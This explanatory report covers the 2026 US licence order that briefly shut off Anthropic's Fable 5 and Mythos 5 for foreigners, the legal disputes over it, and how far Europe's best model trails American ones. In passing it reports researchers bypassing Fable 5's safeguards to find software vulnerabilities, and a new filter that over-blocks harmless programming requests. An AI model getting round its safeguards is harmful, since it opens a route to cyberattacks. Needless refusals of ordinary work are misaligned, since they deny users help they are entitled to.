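# Effects of US Export Restrictions on Frontier AI Models on European AI Competitiveness and Catch-Up

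## What did the United States restrict, and for whom?

US export restrictions on frontier AI models limit which foreigners may use the most capable AI systems that American companies make. In the main example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, on June 12, 2026 that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

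The episode left Europeans asking whether losing the best American models would set European AI back or push Europe to build its own. The answer depends partly on a disputed claim that the leading laboratories are close to building AI systems that can speed up their own development. If they are, a lag that would matter little in an ordinary industry could become very hard to close. In the European debate, "kill switch" became the common term for several different events in 2026, only one of which was a legal bar on foreigners.

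### Using a model and holding one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and look for faults in somebody else's software. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Europeans mostly reach American frontier models over the internet. An individual can pay for a subscription and use a model through a website or an app. A company that wants to build a model into its own product uses an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers. Many firms buy API access from a cloud provider they already use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists all of these channels: Anthropic's own apps and developer platform, and the clouds of Amazon,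 Google and Microsoft.

In each case the model stays on computers that the developer or the cloud provider controls, and the customer receives only its answers. For practical purposes, a model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking anyone's permission. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Well-known examples are the Chinese model families Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models.

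A government cannot cut off a foreign user of an open-weight model once the user has downloaded it. If the user relies on an API instead, the government can order the provider to end access, and the user loses the model the same day. Hosting the model on servers in Europe does not protect the customer, at least under an order like the one of June 2026, which was based on the user's nationality and applied everywhere.

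### From Project Glasswing to the June order

Anthropic itself set the first limits on these models. In April 2026 it shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions and warned that the model's skill at finding security holes in software made wider distribution too risky (Fortune, 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these users look for weaknesses in important software so that they can be fixed before attackers find them.

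On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to AI models. Officials had 60 days to design classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency was to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

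A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg News, which saw the letter (News Times, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes.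 Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models covered by the order worldwide, even for Americans, whom the order did not bar from using them. Its older models stayed available to everyone, so European customers fell back by one generation.

The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Anthropic tested it and concluded that several weaker models, including an open-weight one, could identify the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks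 of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to minimize the finding, and the government has disclosed much less.

Two weeks into the shutdown, in a second letter dated June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes the terms, which kept Fable 5 under control and let Lutnick change the list at any time. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). For the next four days, access depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality, so a Spanish engineer at a listed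 American firm could use Mythos 5 but a Spanish firm could not.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, while customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer. Anthropic had trained a new filter for the model that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on June 26, and was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

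Commerce attached conditions when it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on the letter seen by Reuters, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own statement, Anthropic also committed to giving government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assigning staff to work with them, and providing a share of its computing power for government research. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers have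 no standing in the arrangement, and Lutnick did not consult them before imposing or lifting the controls.

### How use of a model became an export

American export controls apply to items. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations that fill in its details, an item can be a physical good, software, or "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, normally publishes rules on which items need a licence and for which destinations. It can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that specified exports now need a licence. Anthropic received such a letter on June 12.

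Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in an analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's complaint that he gave no specifics is compatible with that report, because he stated the legal finding without the facts behind it.

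If a model is a controlled item, giving someone use of it counts as releasing it to them. Releasing it to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States, where the legal term is a "deemed export". Exporting without the required licence is illegal. By this reasoning, a German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence, just as a bank in Frankfurt did.

Every step of this can be challenged, starting with the idea that a model is an item. Earlier American policy dealt with weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that published weights were exempt and that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria. Wiley Rein's *BIS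 Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reproduces the list of 18 foreign destinations for which BIS would presume to approve a licence. Ten of them are European Union members, and the other 17 members, including Poland and Austria, faced a presumption of refusal. But companies that only used a model through an API received no weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule in any case. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, the June letter was the first US action to treat the model itself as controlled technology, and it leaves open which other item the model is supposed to be necessary for.

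The argument that remote use counts as an export is even weaker. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would also give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown argues that lawmakers would hardly need to grant this power if BIS already had it.

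The rule on military intelligence, section 744.22, is tied to named countries, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, including Danes and Canadians. Mayer Brown's lawyers grant that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some basis in fact, but they call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Probably the best defence of the requirement is that an intelligence service can open an account from any country, so a control that covered only users in China and Russia would be easy to evade. This practical argument supports a broad rule, but it does not settle whether section 744.22 permits one.

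On June 18, four House members from both parties questioned whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler testified in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that, in his view, is-informed letters do not need one. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down as beyond the government's powers.

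The June 2 executive order gives the critics limited support. Its clause against mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Lutnick's letter ten days later therefore did not breach the order, although the two were hard to reconcile as policy.

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, the technology policy analyst Nick Reiners (2026) describes the order as a hasty reaction to a reported safeguard failure, made with the only tool the administration had, rather than a move against US allies. The legal record fits his reading fairly well. Any user can exploit a gap in a model's safeguards, but the export statute lets the government restrict only foreigners' access. The president had just disclaimed domestic licensing, so an official who wanted Fable 5 off the market quickly would have ended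 up with an order against foreigners whatever he thought of Europe. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had declared a supply-chain risk in March after a quarrel over military uses of its models. European customers lose access whether or not the administration meant to target them.

### Licences, staggered releases and built-in limits

A licence requirement is the only 2026 restriction that explicitly applies to foreigners. A company can be prosecuted for violating the requirement, which lasts until the government lifts it. The Anthropic letter of June 12 is the only known case of a licence requirement on the use of an AI model.

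OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month, but the legal position was different because the government made a request and there was no licence or order. OpenAI previewed the model to the government, then released it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal, but went along with it. Everyone outside the group had to wait, both in the United States and abroad, and OpenAI's description of the group included no nationality criterion.

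A staggered release can still disadvantage foreigners because someone has to choose who gets early access. Under the June 2 order, the government helps choose the early partners, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An American official with those aims will think first of American banks, hospitals and power companies. All the recipients Commerce approved for Mythos 5 on June 26 were American.

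The third kind of restriction is built into the product. Developers train their models to decline certain dangerous tasks and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block it when it looks harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers stop a cybersecurity request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. OpenAI set a comparable limit on its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. These limits apply to the task, so a penetration tester in Lisbon gets the same refusal as one in Denver.

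Mythos 5 exists because some defenders need the functions that Fable 5 withholds, and both Anthropic and the government now control access to it. Anthropic had planned to bring 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries into Project Glasswing, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report from early July, which adds that Commerce can still withdraw access. A few days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which allies may use the most cyber-capable models. Because access depends on both the developer's safety limits and the government's choice of allies, a European ministry that is refused may find it hard to learn which was responsible.

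### The rules in early December 2026

In October, more than three months after Lutnick lifted the June order, Reiners wrote that US controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the mid-June G7 summit, where American and European leaders discussed privileged access for trusted partners. This seems to conflict with the lifting of the order, which Reiners knew about, since his article calls the shutoff brief. The source he links for the claim is a Reuters report on the original order, published on June 13, before the summit talks, and he cites no later measure.

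The published rules have, if anything, loosened. In mid-November BIS released a rule on advanced chips, in force from November 19, that repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, among other changes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also removed the control on model weights. That control had never had any practical effect, but it was the only general rule in American export law that dealt with frontier models, and BIS did not replace it with a rule on access to models.

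The November rule restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents out more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or other countries on an American list of concern. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers chips already in place if their use changes. The rule therefore affects a Finnish data centre operator with a large Chinese customer, but not a Finnish company that uses Claude or ChatGPT.

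The rule bears on the legal argument over the June letter. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity to a customer is not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act on the apparent premise that it needed new powers. The bill has not become law, but BIS has restricted remote access anyway. Its approach is more cautious than in June, because the licence applies to the chips, which are clearly items under the existing Act, and a change in who uses them counts as a transfer. Still, the department has now twice claimed authority over remote use that it once disclaimed, the second time in a published regulation.

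In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord on internal safety controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. When officials met the signatories again on December 3, they agreed that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the agreed steps concerns foreign users.

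No new licence requirement on access to a model, and no formal scheme ranking countries by trust, has come to light since June 30. Reiners's sentence is therefore wrong about the law, but it is more defensible as a description of practice. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The same month, Kessler told the House committee that developers who avoid the voluntary route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A company that saw Anthropic lose its best product in an evening has reason to follow the administration's wishes without a second letter. As of early December, no American rule prohibits European access to these models, but Europeans have no right to it, and US officials can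 still restrict it without publishing a rule.

The claim that nothing new has happened could be wrong, because BIS sends is-informed letters privately, to one company at a time. The June letter became public because Anthropic announced it within hours. A letter that switched off a model in general use would be noticed the same day, but one about a model still in testing, or about a handful of foreign customers, might not become public for months.

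## How far behind the leading models is European AI?

How much a new cut-off would hurt Europe depends on what Europeans could use instead of American models. The strongest European substitute in late 2026 is Mistral Large 4, from the Paris company Mistral. It trails the best American models by roughly four to seven months on a widely used index. That estimate covers only companies that train models, and far more European firms use models than train them.

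Competitiveness in AI has three layers. Model developers such as Mistral train general-purpose models. Application firms build products on models that others may have trained. Lovable, in Stockholm, sells a service that turns a description in everyday language into working software. The third layer is industries that use AI in their own work, such as healthcare, carmaking and banking. A region can do well in the second and third layers without training its own models, provided that someone will sell it access to theirs. Europe is clearly behind in training models. Its application firms and industries are in a stronger position, but many of them rely on models from abroad.

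### Which companies count as European

Many of the figures in the current debate come from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, who presented a blueprint in Brussels on November 30. He counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026). That count includes the United Kingdom in Europe. It is less clear whether his shares of investment and computing power do too, because Adevărul gives them as Europe's, while Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l'Europa* attributes the same numbers to the European Union.

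Google DeepMind is hard to place in any such count because it has its headquarters in London but has belonged to Google since 2014. Google sells DeepMind's main models as Gemini and released more than two of them in 2025, so a European total of two that includes Britain must credit them to the United States. That is the right way to assess the risk of a cut-off, because Google decides who can use Gemini and has to obey American orders. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June could lock British researchers in London out of a model they had helped to build. DeepMind should still count as European in a comparison of talent.

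The tally also depends on which models the compilers consider notable. Mistral (2025) released four models on December 2, 2025 alone, twice the tally's European total for the year. The count is good evidence that few European models had much impact, but a poor guide to how capable the best one is.

### Mistral Large 4 against the leaders

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026 and the finished model a month later. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, but uses only 52 billion of them for each piece of text. This makes it cheaper to run. Large 4 is an open-weight model, so a cut-off would not affect companies that have downloaded it.

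Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, described Large 4 at its release as the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. The table gives scores on version 4.3.2 of the company's Intelligence Index, the version then in use, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* and Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*.

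| Model | Developer | Country | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 52.7 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 44.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 39.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | France | 38.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | United States | 38.1 |

Mistral was about 14 points behind Astra and 8 behind the best Chinese model. The gap to the best American model may have been larger, because Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by then. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with less than a third as many parameters as Mistral's model, so size alone does not explain Mistral's position among the open models.

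European customers with access to American models can get the same average quality as Mistral's Large 4 for about a quarter of the price. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, matches Large 4 on the index. Journal du Net lists Luna at $0.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Mistral now charges about $2.10, half its original list price.

The average hides large differences between tasks. In Journal du Net's table, Large 4 scores 15.8% on a test of legal work, against 5.4% for Astra, and the two are about level on financial analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Large 4 scores 22.7% and Astra 59.6%. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis's own chart puts Mistral at 27% on that test.

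Mistral's best result was 82% on a test of finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both models declined some of the cybersecurity tasks. On DeepsecBench, another of the three cybersecurity tests, Astra scored 37% and Mistral 16%. Much of Mistral's lead in this field therefore probably comes from the American models' safeguards rather than from greater skill. Mistral's model is still useful to European security teams for tasks the American models refuse.

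### Converting points into months

Finding when an American model first reached Mistral's score converts a gap in points into a lag in time. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for open-weight models, matching each with the earliest proprietary model at the same level. For Large 4, the available scores give only a range of possible lags.

The lower end comes from Claude Fable 5, which went on sale on June 9. Artificial Analysis gives it 50 on version 4.3 of the index, well above Mistral's 38. (Version 4.3.2 is a minor revision, and models on both lists have the same rounded scores.) So an American model had passed Mistral's level at least four months before Large 4 appeared. This probably happened even earlier, because in June Artificial Analysis (2026) scored two older American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only four and five points below Fable 5 on the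 version then in use.

The lag is at most about seven months if Mistral's Large 4 is stronger than the Chinese model GLM-5.2, as it appears to be. GLM-5.2 was not among the five best open-weight models that Artificial Analysis listed in September, the fifth of which scored 36. The online chart pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so no American model would have reached Large 4's level before then. The argument for this upper end is weaker than the one for the lower end because it combines scores from different versions of the index.

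A second index, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, is consistent with this estimate. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Several Chinese open models beat Mistral's Large 4, so Mistral is probably somewhat more than four months behind.

The estimate's reliability depends on the index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 5.0.1, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In the main knowledge-work test, a model gets the files of a simulated business project and must produce finished documents. A panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grades them, to limit any bias towards a grader's own model family. The tests are mainly in English, so a Polish insurer or a French court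 would learn little from them about how well a model handles Polish or French. Mistral says it took particular care over its French training data.

The company also revises the index often, which changes the scale each time. Fable 5 dropped from 60 on version 4.1 to 50 on version 4.3 after changes to the tests. Large 4 went from 38 to 26 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 on October 27. The finished model scores a point higher than the preview on the new version, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. Mistral's previous best model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on version 5, as Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* shows, so Large 4 was a big improvement for Mistral. Scores are fairly stable within a version. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its graders and updated one test in August, most models moved by less than a point and the largest rise was 2.7. Mistral's near-tie with Luna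 is therefore within the noise, but its gap to Astra is far too large to be noise.

The size of the gap can still depend on the measure used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, while a lead of about seven points remained on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

A lag of four to seven months may understate how far behind Europe is, for two reasons. First, it compares public releases, and laboratories can have more capable models than the ones they sell, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the two months before Fable 5 went on sale. Second, Mistral does worst in the fields that matter most if AI is about to speed up AI research. On version 5.0, its Large 4 model scores 40.6 out of 100 in knowledge work and 31.7 in the general category, but only 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science (Raschka, 2026).

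The leading models also keep improving, so Mistral has to improve at the same pace just to avoid falling further behind. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 on October 28 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it (Artificial Analysis, *Comparison of Models*).

### Chips, money and people

Europe has a much smaller share of the resources used to train models than of the world economy. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's decline, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5% and the United States' at 80%, but its summary cites no source for these numbers. Snabe also puts Europe's share below 5%, but both estimates may come from the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

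Snabe estimates that two American data-centre sites with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts will have more AI capacity by the end of 2026 than all of Europe. (Data-centre operators state size in electric power because chips need so much of it.) Mistral plans to have one gigawatt by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), whose benchmark figures for the model look unreliable. Even if the plan succeeds, Mistral will have less than half the capacity that those two sites should have by the end of 2026.

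Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, Journal du Net reports. Two years earlier, Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly held 600,000, according to Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024). The comparison is rough, since Mistral's chips are newer and Meta would not use its whole stock for one model, but it shows that a small, well-run developer can stay within months of the frontier with a tiny fraction of the hardware. Europe's chip shortage may matter more after training, when a model must serve millions of users.

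Snabe wants to raise Europe's share of computing power to 15% by 2030. World capacity is growing, and even if it only doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now to reach that share. The EU already has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers, and plans seven much larger "gigafactories", as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the launch of the blueprint (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

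Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, doubted in 2024 that public supercomputers could close Europe's gap in AI. The existing machines were designed for scientific research, and each had at most a few thousand suitable chips. At more than $30,000 each, the chips in Meta's data centre alone would have cost $18 billion, over twice the EU's supercomputing budget for 2021 to 2027. Bruegel's more important objection was that a company also needs customers to recover the cost of training. Google can add a new model to its search engine the week it is released. European start-ups lack a home-grown platform of that size, large European cloud providers and plentiful private capital, so many turn to American technology companies, which have all three.

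Data centres also need land, permits and electricity. Industrial power costs more in most of Europe than in the United States. *Europe 2031* recommends special economic zones, a targeted energy policy and much faster permitting to bring tens of gigawatts of computing to the continent.

The investment figures fit Bruegel's account. Europe attracted 5 to 6% of the world's private investment in AI in 2025, according to Snabe's blueprint. Bruegel reported that the EU received 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that Europe's share is growing.

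Europe is stronger in AI talent, at least at the start of researchers' careers. Bruegel found that the EU does comparatively well at training AI researchers and producing AI patents, but that much of the benefit flows to the United States. Pay is an obvious reason. Another is that researchers who want to work on the largest training runs have hardly any employers to choose from inside the EU. London is a partial exception because DeepMind is based there, although its owner, Google, gets the benefit.

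### How European firms use AI

According to the blueprint, about one company in five uses AI, mainly for writing text, marketing and administration. These uses are helpful, but a firm can fairly easily replace a tool that drafts its newsletters. Snabe wants companies to move on to systems that act in factories, vehicles and hospitals, where the gains would be greater but losing a model would also be more disruptive.

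The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how exposed Europe is to a cut-off, because it doesn't show how intensively firms use AI or whose models they use. A firm where one employee writes advertisements with ChatGPT counts the same as a firm that runs its customer service on Mistral. Dependence on US models is also hard to see from outside, since a company may buy accounting software from a German supplier that sends every request to a model in the United States.

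Some obstacles to wider use of American models in Europe come from European data-protection concerns, not US policy. In 2024 Meta held back its most advanced models from the EU at the request of the Irish data-protection authority, which questioned Meta's use of personal posts as training data. *Europe 2031* describes most European civil servants as barred from frontier systems on data-protection grounds.

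Press reports have made the blueprint's timeline unclear. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presents the envoy's warning as a deadline for catching up in the AI race. Fuller accounts, including Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*, describe 12 to 18 months to speed up AI adoption and stay competitive, which is a much more modest aim than matching Astra.

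### Europe's strengths

Europe's strongest position in the AI supply chain is in chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced processors. Every leading American and Chinese laboratory wants more of these processors, and *Europe 2031* calls ASML the one bottleneck on which the whole race depends. This gives Europe bargaining power, but it does not give European developers more chips, because ASML sells its machines to chipmakers and most of the finished AI processors go outside Europe.

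The case for European industrial AI rests on manufacturers' data. Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* summarises a Financial Times interview in which Snabe said that developers train large language models mostly on text anyone can collect. An AI system that runs a production line needs records of how that line behaves, which the manufacturer owns. Europe has many such manufacturers and the engineers to interpret the records. Snabe argues that specialised models for these uses would be cheaper to build than frontier models and more valuable.

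He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which stands to gain from such a policy, and the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest after complaints from campaign groups. He also concedes that the data sit in separate databases belonging to companies that may not want to share them. Still, *Europe 2031* reaches a similar conclusion, despite being much more pessimistic. It considers Europe unlikely to still be able to compete meaningfully in language models, and recommends robotics and industrial AI instead.

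Application firms like Lovable don't have to pay for training and can switch to whichever model is best that month, but their competitors can do the same. Bruegel noted in 2024 that more than a dozen specialised versions of existing models were appearing every hour. Europe has also produced few very large technology companies, with only four of the world's top 50, according to Fakti's account of the blueprint.

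Bruegel nonetheless advised the EU to concentrate on applications and stop trying to match the United States at the frontier. A company doesn't need its own frontier model to become more productive, and building on an existing one costs far less. Bruegel also recommended making it easier for European start-ups to work with large American technology companies. In 2024 the main risk in such a partnership was that the American company would exploit its stronger position. Since June 2026 European partners have also had to consider that the US government may stop the American company from supplying them.

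## What does Europe lose when access is cut?

Losing access to a model sets a user back by the difference between that model and the best one they can still use. In June 2026 the difference was small for most people because Anthropic's previous models stayed available. An order covering every American developer would do much more harm, because Europeans would have to fall back on Mistral's Large 4 or a Chinese open-weight model, which are months behind.

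Losing access would harm Europe in four areas: employees' daily work, products that European firms build on American models, cyber defence, and the tools that Europe's own AI researchers use.

### Who loses, and how quickly

Employees lose access the same day, but most can open a rival service within minutes. An accountant in Milan who drafts letters with Claude would barely notice the change if ChatGPT were still available. The lasting harm is to people whose work is near the limit of what AI can do. A programmer may hand several hours of work to an agent, an AI system that completes multi-step tasks by itself. A slightly weaker agent may fail halfway, and the programmer has to find out where it failed.

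If a firm's product relies on a single model and that model is withdrawn, the product stops working for every customer at once. A firm that has prepared a second model can switch in hours, but its engineers still have to retest the product, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. Shamir (2026) points out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that Lovable, for example, is built on American frontier models. If an order barred only foreigners, Lovable's American competitors would keep the better model and could win its customers.

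Few firms can have been in this position in June. According to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), published three days after the shutdown, probably no European company had yet built its whole business model around such new systems. This is an editor's guess, not a survey result, but the models' release dates support it. Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year would do far more damage.

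AI researchers use the same coding agents as other programmers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI use in 17% of recent pull requests (proposed code changes) in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The true share is higher because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. The sample is international, but Europeans are unlikely to be far below the average. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking.

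If access is cut, a researcher at Mistral can switch to an older agent or run an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The loss would take longer to notice than in a business that serves customers every day, because it would show up when the next European model came out late or weaker than planned. The size of the loss would depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### A rough estimate of the cost

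A simple multiplication shows roughly how large the productivity loss could be. Suppose that employees use AI in 10% of working hours, that the next-best model is inadequate for 20% of that work, and that employees are 10% less productive on that portion without the better model. The loss over a year is 10% × 20% × 10%, or 0.2% of output. Over 18 days it is about 0.01%. A company that produces €100 million a year would lose about €200,000 in a year and €10,000 in 18 days.

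All three inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Europe. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

| Illustrative case | Hours that use AI | Share of that work where the substitute is inadequate | Productivity difference there | Loss over a year | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Heavier use of AI | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
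| Wider gap between models | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Heavier use and wider gap | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.12% |

Doubling any single input doubles the loss. The gap between the best models and the substitute matters most because it affects two inputs. As the gap widens, the substitute becomes inadequate for more tasks and falls further behind on each of them, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

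The loss from a long cut-off depends on whether the gap keeps growing. If the gap starts as in the first row and widens by the same amount every year, the loss is 0.2% of output in the first year, 0.8% in the second and 1.8% in the third, a total of 2.8% of a year's output. If the substitutes improve as fast as the American models and the gap stays constant, the total loss over three years is only 0.6%.

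The calculation assumes that work continues at a lower quality. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, warned of serious economic damage if processes can't function without strong AI. If the affected work stopped, the productivity difference in the first row would be 100% and the yearly loss 2%. Firms would find workarounds well within a year, but a stoppage of a few weeks could still cost more than a year of slightly worse answers.

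Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, compares this danger to flooding. Dependence on American technology costs little in most years but a great deal in a bad one, so a typical year is a poor guide to how much protection is worth buying. His claim that the severity of a cut-off matters more than its probability goes too far, because the price of flood insurance depends on both. If the 2.4% loss in the last row had a 5% chance of occurring each year, the expected cost would be 0.12% of output a year, which would justify limited spending on alternatives.

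### Italy's month without ChatGPT

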